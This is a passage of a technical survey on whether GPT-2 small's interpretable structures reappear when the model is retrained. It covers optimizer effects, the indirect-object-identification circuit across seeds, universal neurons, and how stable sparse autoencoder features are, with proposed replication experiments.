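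Another solution is to choose an older script. The one that set the record on 18 October 2024 has rotary positions, squared ReLU, query-key normalisation and Muon, but not the separate output matrix, the softcap, the skip connections, the value embeddings or the sliding windows, which were added later. Everything that a layer receives still passes through the residual stream. The run took 12 minutes on eight H100s, or 1.6 GPU-hours, which is about $5.50 at the 2024 price of $3.44 an hour. flukeskywalker's simplified baselines serve a similar purpose. Training for an extra ten minutes or so is much less work than writing new tools.

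### What Muon changes inside a model

The optimizer doesn't affect the shapes of the weights, so all the tools above work on a model that has GPT-2's architecture but was trained with Muon. One example is muteptr's model, which differs from GPT-2 small only in its training. But Muon may lead the model to learn different things, in which case findings about GPT-2 small might not carry over.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) tested which parts of a transformer benefit from Muon by training some matrices with Muon and the rest with Adam, then comparing the losses. The reported losses are for one of its model designs, and a second design gave the same order.

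| Matrices trained with Muon | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Query and key | 3.893 |
| Value and output | 3.764 |
| Value, output and MLP | 3.586 |

Applying Muon to the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, improves the loss by only 0.03, compared with 0.34 for the MLPs together with the value and output matrices, which determine what a head copies. This suggests that attention patterns might differ less between Muon and Adam models than neurons do, but a lower loss is only indirect evidence of what a matrix has learned.

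*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* attributes the gain to the skewed distribution of real text, where, according to its abstract, a few classes are extremely frequent and a vast number are individually rare. The title claims that Muon learns the rare classes better than Adam, which fits how Muon strengthens weak directions in each update. If this holds for GPT-2 small, a model trained with Muon may have more neurons or features devoted to rare names and odd strings than the original.

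Other work also finds that the optimizer affects which features a network relies on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained networks on images in which both a digit and a pixel predicted the label. The network trained with Muon depended more on the pixel than one trained with plain gradient descent on the same data. The experiment did not include Adam and used a small image task, so it shows that such an effect is possible but not how large it would be in a language model. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared Muon with Adam directly on corrupted images and text, and found that Muon's features held up better in both transformers and image networks. By "features" they mean a network's learned representations in general, not the directions of a sparse autoencoder.

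The most relevant evidence about weights comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who trained GPT-2 small on FineWeb with a recipe from the speedrun repository in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*. They tracked the singular values of each weight matrix as proportions of their sum. These proportions settled after about 1,000 steps, while the matrices kept changing for much longer. This happened with both Adam and Muon, but after settling, the proportions changed about a tenth as much per step with Muon as with Adam.

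Zhang and colleagues' result is hard to interpret as a difference in what the models learned. According to their theory, the change per step depends on the learning rate and the size of the weights, and the two optimizers can differ in both. They also warn that smaller changes don't imply a better model, since adding weight decay to another model increased the changes and lowered the loss. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along its main directions, but not what those directions represent.

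Muon tends to produce weight matrices with more even singular values, because each update is roughly equal in size in all directions. Methods that summarise a head by the one or two strongest directions in its weights may therefore capture a smaller share of what the head does in a Muon model.

No published study seems to have compared circuits or sparse autoencoders between a Muon model and an Adam model that are otherwise alike. Two existing pairs differ in more than the optimizer. flukeskywalker's two baselines also have different output layers. muteptr's Muon model and submarat's AdamW model have the same architecture and trained on a similar amount of FineWeb-Edu, but their learning-rate schedules differ. The speedrun repository's 50-billion-token runs with Muon and Adam are another possible pair, if their architectures match and the weights are available.

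To test whether Muon changes what the model learns, a researcher could train GPT-2's exact architecture on the same text in the same order with AdamW and with Muon, using two seeds for each, and save the weights. At the price of llm.c's run, the four models would cost about $80. The difference between the two AdamW models would show how much varies by chance, and only a larger difference between optimizers would be evidence that Muon has an effect.

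## Do the same circuits form when GPT-2 small is trained again?

Retrained copies of GPT-2 small complete the sentence about Mary and John as reliably as the original. They probably solve it in a similar way, but with different heads, and fewer heads carry the answer. The best evidence comes from five models that a Stanford group trained on OpenWebText in 2021. No published study seems to have looked for this circuit in models trained with nanoGPT or llm.c, or in the speedrun models, so researchers using those models have to infer the answer from related ones or run the test themselves. There also seems to be no such study of GPT-2 small's other known circuits.

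### The name-completion circuit

Researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. In the example the names are Mary, John and John, so Mary remains.

They sorted the circuit's 26 heads into seven classes. The "S" in the table stands for the subject, John.

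| Class | What its heads do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Record on each token which token came before it | 4.11 |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat | 3.0 |
| Induction | Produce the same signal by another route, through the token after the first "John" | 5.5 |
| S-inhibition | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name | 8.6 |
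| Name mover | At the last token, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit | 9.9 |
| Negative name mover | Attend to names and lower their logits | 10.7 |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name only if the name movers are knocked out | 10.2 |

Negative name movers push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong. Backup heads make models harder to compare, because a head can look irrelevant until the researcher removes the heads it backs up.

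### How path patching found the heads

Ordinary activation patching shows that a head matters, but not whether it changes the logits directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these routes.

They run the model on an IOI sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and record every head's output in both runs. They pick one head as the sender and a later point in the model as the receiver, such as the query of a later head or the final logits. They then run the IOI sentence again, but give the receiver the input it would have had if the sender had produced its output from the copy. The other heads between the two keep their original outputs, and the MLPs recompute theirs. Everything after the receiver runs normally, and the fall in the logit difference measures how much that route contributed.

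Suppose, with invented numbers, that patching a head's output along every path lowers the logit difference by 1.5. Patching only its direct path to the logits lowers it by 0.1, and patching only its path to the name movers' queries lowers it by 1.3. The head then works mostly by changing where the name movers attend.

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Patching the direct paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the logits greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching those from 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it. The first three heads, called name movers, gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers passed the residual vector at a name through the matrices that determine what each head writes. The name was among the top five resulting logits in more than 95% of cases for the name movers,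 compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then identified the four S-inhibition heads by path patching to the name movers' queries.

The circuit does not fully account for the behaviour. Variengien, one of the researchers who found it, puts its logit difference at 87% of the whole model's when average activations replace everything outside the circuit. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, got a logit difference of 3.24 with their own version, or 79% of the whole model's 4.11. Their automated search kept only nine heads, all among the circuit's 26, and those nine were enough to do the task. The size of the circuit therefore depends on the method, so comparing two models means little unless the researcher uses the same method on both.

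### Why head numbers cannot carry over

Swapping two heads in a layer leaves the model's predictions unchanged because the layer's output at position *i* is a sum over its heads:

*output(i) = Σₕ Σⱼ aₕ(i, j) Oₕ Vₕ xⱼ*.

Here *xⱼ* is the normalised residual vector at position *j*, *aₕ(i, j)* is the attention weight that head *h* gives to position *j*, *Vₕ* maps *xⱼ* to a value vector, and *Oₕ* maps the value vector to one that can be added to the residual stream. The formula leaves out the biases. The heads' outputs are summed, so their order doesn't matter, and a head's number only records where its weights sit in the file.

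Heads can be reordered freely only within a layer. A head moved from layer 9 to layer 7 would no longer receive what layers 7 and 8 add to the residual stream. Even so, reordering the heads within all 12 layers gives about 10¹⁰⁴ versions of GPT-2 small that differ only in how their heads are numbered.

If a retraining learned the same 26 heads in the same layers but in a random order, each head would have a one-in-twelve chance of getting its original number, so about two would match by luck.

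The same kinds of heads also form at different positions in small models. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes several small transformers that differ only in their seeds. Each has at least one previous-token head and one induction head. The previous-token head is 0.1 in one model and 0.4 in another, and a third model has two, 0.0 and 0.3. The induction heads' numbers also differ.

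### Same behaviour, same algorithm, same components

Since numbers are useless for matching, "the same circuit" could mean several things. This comparison uses three levels of agreement.

- **Same behaviour:** both models give the right name a higher logit than the wrong one.
- **Same algorithm:** both models get there by the same steps, so that some heads detect the repeated name, others pass that signal on, and later ones copy the name that is left.
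- **Same components:** the heads also correspond, with similar numbers of heads in each class, at similar depths and with similar importance.

Each level includes the one before it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes finer distinctions. Two circuits can match in function, in position, in when they form during training, in how their parts interact, or in the region of weight space they occupy. He argues that only a match in function is strictly necessary to call two circuits the same.

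Agreement on the algorithm is the hardest to define, because researchers must first state the algorithm. The three-step procedure gives no answer when both names occur twice, since dropping every repeated name leaves nothing. But in the LessWrong post *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm…*, adding a second "Mary" lowered GPT-2 small's accuracy only from 95.4% to 94.5%, although the duplicate-token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as to a repeated subject. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traced circuits for sentences with two or three mentions of the indirect object. These circuits contain every component of the original, plus 10 or 20 extra connections from the added names. The written procedure therefore simplifies what the heads do, and a retrained model could match it on ordinary sentences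 but differ on sentences that repeat both names.

### Five retrainings from Stanford

Stanford's Mistral project (unrelated to the French company) trained GPT-2 small on OpenWebText five times, using the same recipe with different random seeds. These models are faithful retrainings except that they rescale the attention scores in each layer. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with OpenAI's weights on the IOI task.

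The researchers run the model on a base sentence, in which John gives the drink and the answer is Mary, and a donor sentence, in which Mary gives it and the answer is John. They then replace the outputs of a set of heads at the last token of the base sentence with the same heads' outputs from the donor sentence. The swap succeeds if the model now ranks John above Mary. If swapping two heads succeeds almost every time, those two heads are enough to determine the answer.

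He and colleagues chose the 14 most influential heads in each model and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of sentences. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of heads. The table shows how often the best set of each size switched the answer.

| Model | Accuracy on the task | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
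| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Stanford, seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Stanford, seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Stanford, seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Stanford, seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Stanford, seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

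All six models show the same behaviour, but the original needs three heads and each retraining needs two. These counts are the same at any threshold from about 48% up to the 90% used here. In each retraining, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads is sufficient.

There is indirect evidence that the retrainings learn the same algorithm as OpenAI's model. The three heads in OpenAI's model are all S-inhibition heads, which fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which the name movers attend to John if the S-inhibition signal points to Mary. In every retraining, the pair has exactly one head in layer 8, where two of the original's four S-inhibition heads are, and one in layer 9 or 10, where the original's name movers are. This suggests that each pair consists of an S-inhibition head and a name mover, but a successful swap shows only that the heads carry the answer. Confirming their roles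 would take attention patterns and path patching.

The head numbers are as misleading as expected. The pair in seed 343 is 8.6 and 10.0, which in the original are an S-inhibition head and a name mover, so someone who looked only at that model might conclude that the numbers carry over. The pair in seed 49 includes 10.7, which in the original lowers the logit of the correct name. Seeds 81 and 777 both use 8.7, but this could easily be chance, since five random draws from 12 numbers contain a repeat about 62% of the time.

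#### Seed, text or recipe?

The retrainings resemble one another more than they resemble the original. Their best pairs succeed between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time, compared with 46.6% for OpenAI's model. This could be luck, since the original would have the lowest rate one time in six if all six models came from the same process. But the gap is so large that the cause is more likely something in OpenAI's text or settings, or in Stanford's rescaled attention scores. Telling these apart would require retrainings that change one of them at a time.

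The number of heads in the circuit also depends on the seed. At a stricter threshold of 95%, three of the Stanford models still need two heads, while the other two need three. The number can also change within one run. He and colleagues followed one of the Stanford models over the last 250,000 of its 400,000 training steps. At the 95% threshold, its circuit went from two heads to three and back while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. Small differences in head counts between two models are therefore weak evidence that they work differently.

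Other networks can also differ internally while performing equally well. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. All were perfectly accurate, but at the 90% threshold, ten needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

### How stable single heads are

A broader test is whether each attention head in one model has a counterpart in another, regardless of task. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small ten times on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, five times with the Adam optimizer and five with AdamW. They also trained many smaller models, with 50 seeds for each design.

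They compared attention patterns, the tables of weights that a head gives to earlier tokens. These mean the same thing in every model, unlike directions in the residual stream, because their rows and columns correspond to tokens of the same prompt. For each head, they calculated the cosine similarity between its patterns on 100 prompts and those of every head in the same layer of another model, and kept the best match, so the order of the heads doesn't matter.

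Heads in the middle layers had the worst matches. In an eight-layer model, the average fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models, including GPT-2 small, the least stable layer was usually between two-fifths and four-fifths of the way up. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, are in that range. When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched one at a similar depth, but the matches for middle-layer heads were spread over more layers.

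This is compatible with the Stanford result. Two heads could do the same job on IOI sentences but attend to different things in other text, which would lower their similarity without affecting the circuit. Two heads could also have similar attention patterns but do different jobs, because a head's attention pattern doesn't show what it copies. Bali and colleagues didn't test any task circuits, so their figures are mostly useful as a warning about which layers are likely to cause problems.

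AdamW made the heads clearly more stable than Adam did, with almost no change in perplexity. That is encouraging for nanoGPT and llm.c, which both use AdamW, but nobody seems to have made this comparison for Muon. The researchers also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads, but they measured it with centred kernel alignment, a score for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, so the residual stream and head scores are not on the same scale.

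#### When the heads form

Training length could matter more than the seed for llm.c's model, which processed only 10 billion tokens. Trott studied previous-token heads in Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, using nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads almost always appeared after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. This timing was more consistent across seeds than the heads' layers, which varied a good deal. Trott measured only the heads' attention, not their effect on predictions.

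Induction heads form at a similar stage. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) cites Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) for the finding that they appear after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of all sizes. Trott recounts that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues also found them at similar relative depths across a range of model sizes. An llm.c model should therefore have both types. Name movers and S-inhibition heads are less certain, because they depend on earlier heads and may need more training.

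### Relatives of other sizes

Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through the training of Pythia models and added data from models with up to 12 billion parameters. Name-mover heads emerged after a similar number of training tokens in models of different sizes. The IOI algorithm often stayed the same while individual heads changed, which also fits the Stanford models.

GPT-2 medium is more similar to GPT-2 small, since OpenAI trained both on the same text, but it has a different size and random start. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path patching on GPT-2 medium and found all the parts of the IOI circuit. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in all 1,000 of their examples. GPT-2 small's negative name movers attend to all the names and lower their logits, but head 19.1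 in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name and lowers its logit. This helps the model because the repeated name is the wrong answer, and the head had the largest direct effect of any on the logit difference. The same class of heads can therefore have opposite effects on the answer in different models.

Merullo and colleagues knew which classes of heads to look for, which made them more likely to find the familiar structure than an unfamiliar one. Their second result is a better reason to expect the circuit in other models. They studied a task in which the model sees a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one. Of the 32 heads that mattered most across this task and IOI, 25 took part in both. On the colour task the S-inhibition heads sent a muddled signal, and the model was right only 49.6% of the time. When the researchers adjusted four heads in the middle layers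 to act as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%. If much of the IOI circuit is a general mechanism for choosing among words in the context, it should reduce the loss on many kinds of text, so a second training run would strongly favour it.

This argument doesn't extend to every circuit. Merullo and colleagues point to the greater-than task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In GPT-2 small, the greater-than circuit shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the IOI circuit, so we could infer little about it from success with IOI in a retrained model.

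DistilGPT-2 shows how a circuit can disappear. Its developers halved GPT-2 small's depth to six layers, started from every other layer of the original, and trained the result partly to imitate the original's predictions. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, measured 35.2% accuracy on IOI, against 94.8% for GPT-2 small. Guessing would give 50%, so the smaller model tends to choose the repeated name, and its average logit difference is −0.47, compared with 2.94 for the original. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text is about 49% higher than the original's, which is a substantial gap but not one that would lead a reader to expect complete failure on IOI.

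The greater-than circuit mostly survived in DistilGPT-2, which gives later years a total probability of 0.750, against 0.855 for GPT-2 small. Its head 4.1 has nearly the same attention pattern as the original's 9.1, with a correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as a remapping into a shallower layer. But DistilGPT-2 started with copies of the original's layers, and its layer 4 may well have begun as layer 9, which would also explain why both heads have the number 1. A model trained from random weights doesn't start with copied layers, so DistilGPT-2 is poor evidence for or against the same circuits forming when GPT-2 small is retrained.

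### A test for llm.c's model

A researcher could settle the question for llm.c by training three models from different seeds, for about $60 in total at the May 2024 price, and comparing them with OpenAI's weights and the five Stanford models. Bali and colleagues have also published the weights of their ten GPT-2 small models, which researchers could use to measure how much heads vary when only the seed changes.

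Researchers can compare the models' behaviour by running the same 2,000 sentences through each one, with each name equally often in first place, and recording accuracy and the average logit difference. Published figures aren't suitable for this comparison. GPT-2 small scored 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' test and 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) with the same weights, so the prompts or the rule for a correct answer must have differed. The five Stanford models were all within a point of the original, so a gap of more than five points would be a real difference.

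The search for the heads should use path patching backwards from the logits, with the same code and cut-offs for every model. The TransformerLens notebook that looks for quick, suggestive evidence of the circuit in GPT-2 small is a reasonable place to start. *CircuitKIT* (2026) automates more of the work. It runs six search algorithms on GPT-2 small and compares the top heads with Wang and colleagues' classes.

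The researcher should define each class of head before looking at the new models. A name mover could be a head that has a large positive direct effect and puts the name it attends to among the top five logits at least 80% of the time. An S-inhibition head would attend from the last token to the repeated name, and patching its path to the name movers' queries would move their attention back towards that name. Heads that detect the repeat should attend from the second "John" to the first, or to the token after the first, and should affect the S-inhibition heads.

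Another test keeps only the circuit's heads and replaces the other heads' outputs with their averages over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit in the original GPT-2 small keeps 79% to 87% of the logit difference, so a retrained model's circuit that keeps at least 75% would be comparable. The control keeps random sets of heads instead, with the same number in each layer. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that one random draw is enough when random sets have little effect, but recommends at least five when the effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction.

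An answer-swapping test would repeat He and colleagues' test and find the smallest set of heads that switches the answer. A threshold of 70% is better than 90% because estimates are unreliable close to the threshold, and none of the six models they tested has a best set near 70%. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, they found that an ordinary measurement accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

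The whole procedure should also recover the known circuit in OpenAI's weights. If it doesn't, the fault is in the code or the cut-offs, and the results for the other models can't be trusted.

| Result in at least two of the three llm.c models | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Accuracy more than five points below the original | The behaviour doesn't carry over, so there is no comparable circuit to look for |
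| Accurate, but the heads with the largest direct effect don't copy names, or patching the repeat signal barely changes the logit difference | The algorithm doesn't carry over |
| Repeat detection, inhibition and copying all present, with different numbers of heads or different layers | The algorithm carries over but the components don't |
| The same classes, with head counts and depths that vary no more than among the Stanford models | All three carry over |

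The result in the second row would count as a failure for Wang and colleagues' finding, because the model would solve the task by some other route and their explanation would describe OpenAI's model but not this one. A failure in the first row would be less informative, because llm.c's short training run or its web text could be responsible. Training the same model for longer, or on OpenWebText, would show which was the cause.

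The same table would work for a speedrun model, with one change to the expected classes. Recent speedrun scripts mix the previous token's embedding into the current one, so a model trained with them could lack previous-token heads and still follow the same algorithm.

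## Do the same neurons and features appear in a second training run?

Most individual neurons do not reappear in a second training run. Only about 4% of the neurons in one retraining of GPT-2 small have a clear counterpart in another that differs only in its seed. The features that sparse autoencoders find match more often, but two autoencoders trained on the same model also differ in the features they find, so a mismatch between two models may come partly from the autoencoders. No published study seems to have compared neurons or features between OpenAI's weights and a nanoGPT or llm.c model. The evidence comes from the five Stanford retrainings and from other families of models.

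### Matching neurons by when they fire

A neuron's number is as arbitrary as a head's, so researchers match neurons by their activations. They run both models on the same text, record every neuron's activation at every token, and compute the Pearson correlation for each pair of neurons, one from each model:

*r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σ (aₜ − ā)² × Σ (bₜ − b̄)²)*.

Here *aₜ* and *bₜ* are the two activations at token *t*, and *ā* and *b̄* are their averages. The result is 1 if the two neurons always rise and fall in proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

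Suppose, with invented numbers, that models A and B have three neurons each and the text has four tokens.

| Token | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olives | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monday | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| chairs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rice | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In model B, the first neuron responds to capital letters, the second to plurals and the third to food, as A1 does. A1's deviations from its average are 1, −1, −1 and 1, and B3's are half as large, so *r* = 2 / √(4 × 1) = 1.

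A high correlation doesn't prove that two neurons match, because among tens of thousands of candidates some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. Researchers therefore repeat the search after replacing B's neurons with random mixtures of them. For example, they might replace B1, B2 and B3 with 2B1 − B2 + 2B3, 2B1 + 2B2 − B3 and −B1 + 2B2 + 2B3, which is a rotation apart from a constant factor. If neurons are meaningful units, real neurons should match better than mixtures do.

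| Neuron | Best correlation with a neuron in B | Best correlation with a mixture | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| A2 | 0.707 | 0.943 | −0.236 |
| A3 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0 |

Only A1 has a real counterpart. A2 responds to both capitals and plurals, while model B splits the same information between two neurons, so a mixture matches A2 better than either neuron does. A neuron's lack of a counterpart therefore doesn't prove that the other model lacks the information. In a real layer with 3,072 neurons, a random mixture contains very little of any one neuron, so a true counterpart stands out more clearly than in this example.

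### How many neurons are universal

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues applied this method to the five Stanford models, using 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. Each pair of models has 1.36 billion pairs of neurons, so their program kept running totals instead of storing the activations. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation, averaged over the four other models, was above 0.5.

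In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons (about 1,530 of 36,864) counted as universal, compared with 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small, so size can't fully explain the difference.

They also say no cut-off is principled, and the choice greatly affects how many neurons count as universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined saved checkpoints of the same five models. Three-quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of neurons were universal at a cut-off of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues compared the models pair by pair and used only 5 million tokens.

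Even so, 4% is probably too high an estimate of the universal share for the original and an llm.c model. Gurnee and colleagues chose models with the same design and training text to see how much agreement was possible under favourable conditions. OpenAI's model and llm.c's differ in training text, settings and training length. In the Stanford models, the universal share at the 0.5 cut-off rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000. llm.c trains for fewer than 20,000 steps, so its model may have even fewer universal neurons.

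#### What the universal neurons do

Universal neurons tend to have large weights and to fire rarely but strongly, as one would expect of neurons that respond to one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues sorted them into families using several hundred automated tests. Most of their examples come from the 24-layer GPT-2 medium.

| Family | What the neurons respond to or do | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
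| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | One letter and, more weakly, words that begin with it; found for 18 of the 26 letters | – |
| Previous-token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | Mostly layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The token's place in the context | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout |
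| Semantic | Topics such as medicine, or places in Canada | – |
| Prediction and suppression | Raise or lower the logits of a group of tokens, such as years | The second half, with suppression mostly at the very end |

A few neurons control how confident the model is. They add a large vector to the residual stream that barely changes any logit directly but increases *σ*, the number the final LayerNorm divides by. This shrinks all the logits towards each other and makes the model's prediction less certain. Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron in both sizes of GPT-2 they studied, each paired with another that does the opposite.

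The distribution of neuron types is more consistent across training runs than the individual neurons are. In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the layers, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. A finding like "late neurons suppress tokens" is therefore much more likely to hold in llm.c's model than a finding about one neuron. Speedrun models have no learned position vectors, so position neurons may be missing there or depend on attention instead.

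Nandan and colleagues also tested whether universal neurons matter more than others. Setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions a great deal, mostly because of neurons in the first layer, while zeroing non-universal neurons changed them little. They describe the non-universal neurons they zeroed as controls in one place and as all the non-universal neurons in another. If they zeroed all of them, about 94% of the neurons, the small effect would be very surprising, so someone should repeat the test before relying on it.

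### Two autoencoders on the same model

Gurnee and colleagues concluded that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour, and proposed repeating the comparison with sparse autoencoder features. An autoencoder's encoder computes a coefficient for each feature, and its decoder contains the features' directions. Autoencoder training also starts from random weights, so before comparing features across two models, a researcher has to know how much two autoencoders trained on the same model differ.

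Two such autoencoders describe the same space, so their features are easy to compare by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed. They paired the features one to one to maximize the average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same pairing and both similarities were at least 0.7.

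Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of each one's features still appeared in none of the others. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in a second autoencoder fired on fragments inside longer words. A researcher with only the second autoencoder might never learn that the model represents such citations.

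#### Why the percentages vary

The share of features that runs have in common depends partly on how strictly researchers define a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures, from loosest to strictest: the average of each feature's best similarity, the share of features whose best similarity is above 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's rule.

The type of autoencoder also matters. Many recent ones keep only the *k* largest coefficients for each activation (TopK), while older ones add a penalty on the sum of the coefficients (L1). Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, about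 75% did. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| Autoencoder type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

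L1 autoencoders find almost the same features every time but reconstruct the activations less well. Among TopK autoencoders, agreement falls as *k* rises. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found about 64% of features stable at *k* = 64, 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. It also found that statistics from a single autoencoder predict stability fairly well. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranks them correctly about 87% of the time, compared with 61% using firing frequency alone.

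More training reduces the unstable share only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, it was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

#### What the unstable features are

Unstable features affect GPT-2's predictions less than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the reconstructed activations and found that deleting stable features damaged the predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features fire less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation.

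However, the unstable features together span nearly the same part of the residual stream in each autoencoder, although their individual directions differ. Suppose a layer represents capitals and plurals in a single plane. One autoencoder could have a feature for each, while another could have two features that both mix them, like neuron A2 in the example above. To test whether this could happen, the researchers made artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Their autoencoders found the other 80 nearly every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

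Features with similar directions can also have different effects on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies the image model DINOv2, recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have similar directions and how many have the same effect.

### Matching features between two models

Researchers match features between separately trained models by correlating their activations, as they do for neurons. Cosine similarity doesn't work because the same direction means different things in each model. The original GPT-2 small and its retrainings use the same tokenizer, so their activations can be compared token by token.

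Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, measured the disagreement between autoencoders and between models on the same scale. They trained autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-160M and found each feature's best correlation with a feature from another set, using a million tokens of OpenWebText. The averages were:

- 0.81 for a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia model
- 0.76 for autoencoders on a Pythia model trained with another seed
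- 0.74 for autoencoders on Mamba, a language model that uses a running state in place of attention

The score after retraining Pythia was 0.24 below a perfect match of 1, and changing only the autoencoders already put it 0.19 below. By this rough calculation, the autoencoders account for about four-fifths of the disagreement between two trainings of the same model. Comparing GPT-2 small with llm.c's model using one autoencoder for each would therefore make the two models look much more different than they are.

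Simple features also matched more closely than complex ones, which the averages don't show. Pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly respond to single tokens, such as a word or punctuation mark, and any two models that read the same tokens could easily have such features. Features for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Each feature is also paired with its best match among nearly 300,000 candidates in the other Pythia model, so chance alone would put the average above zero.

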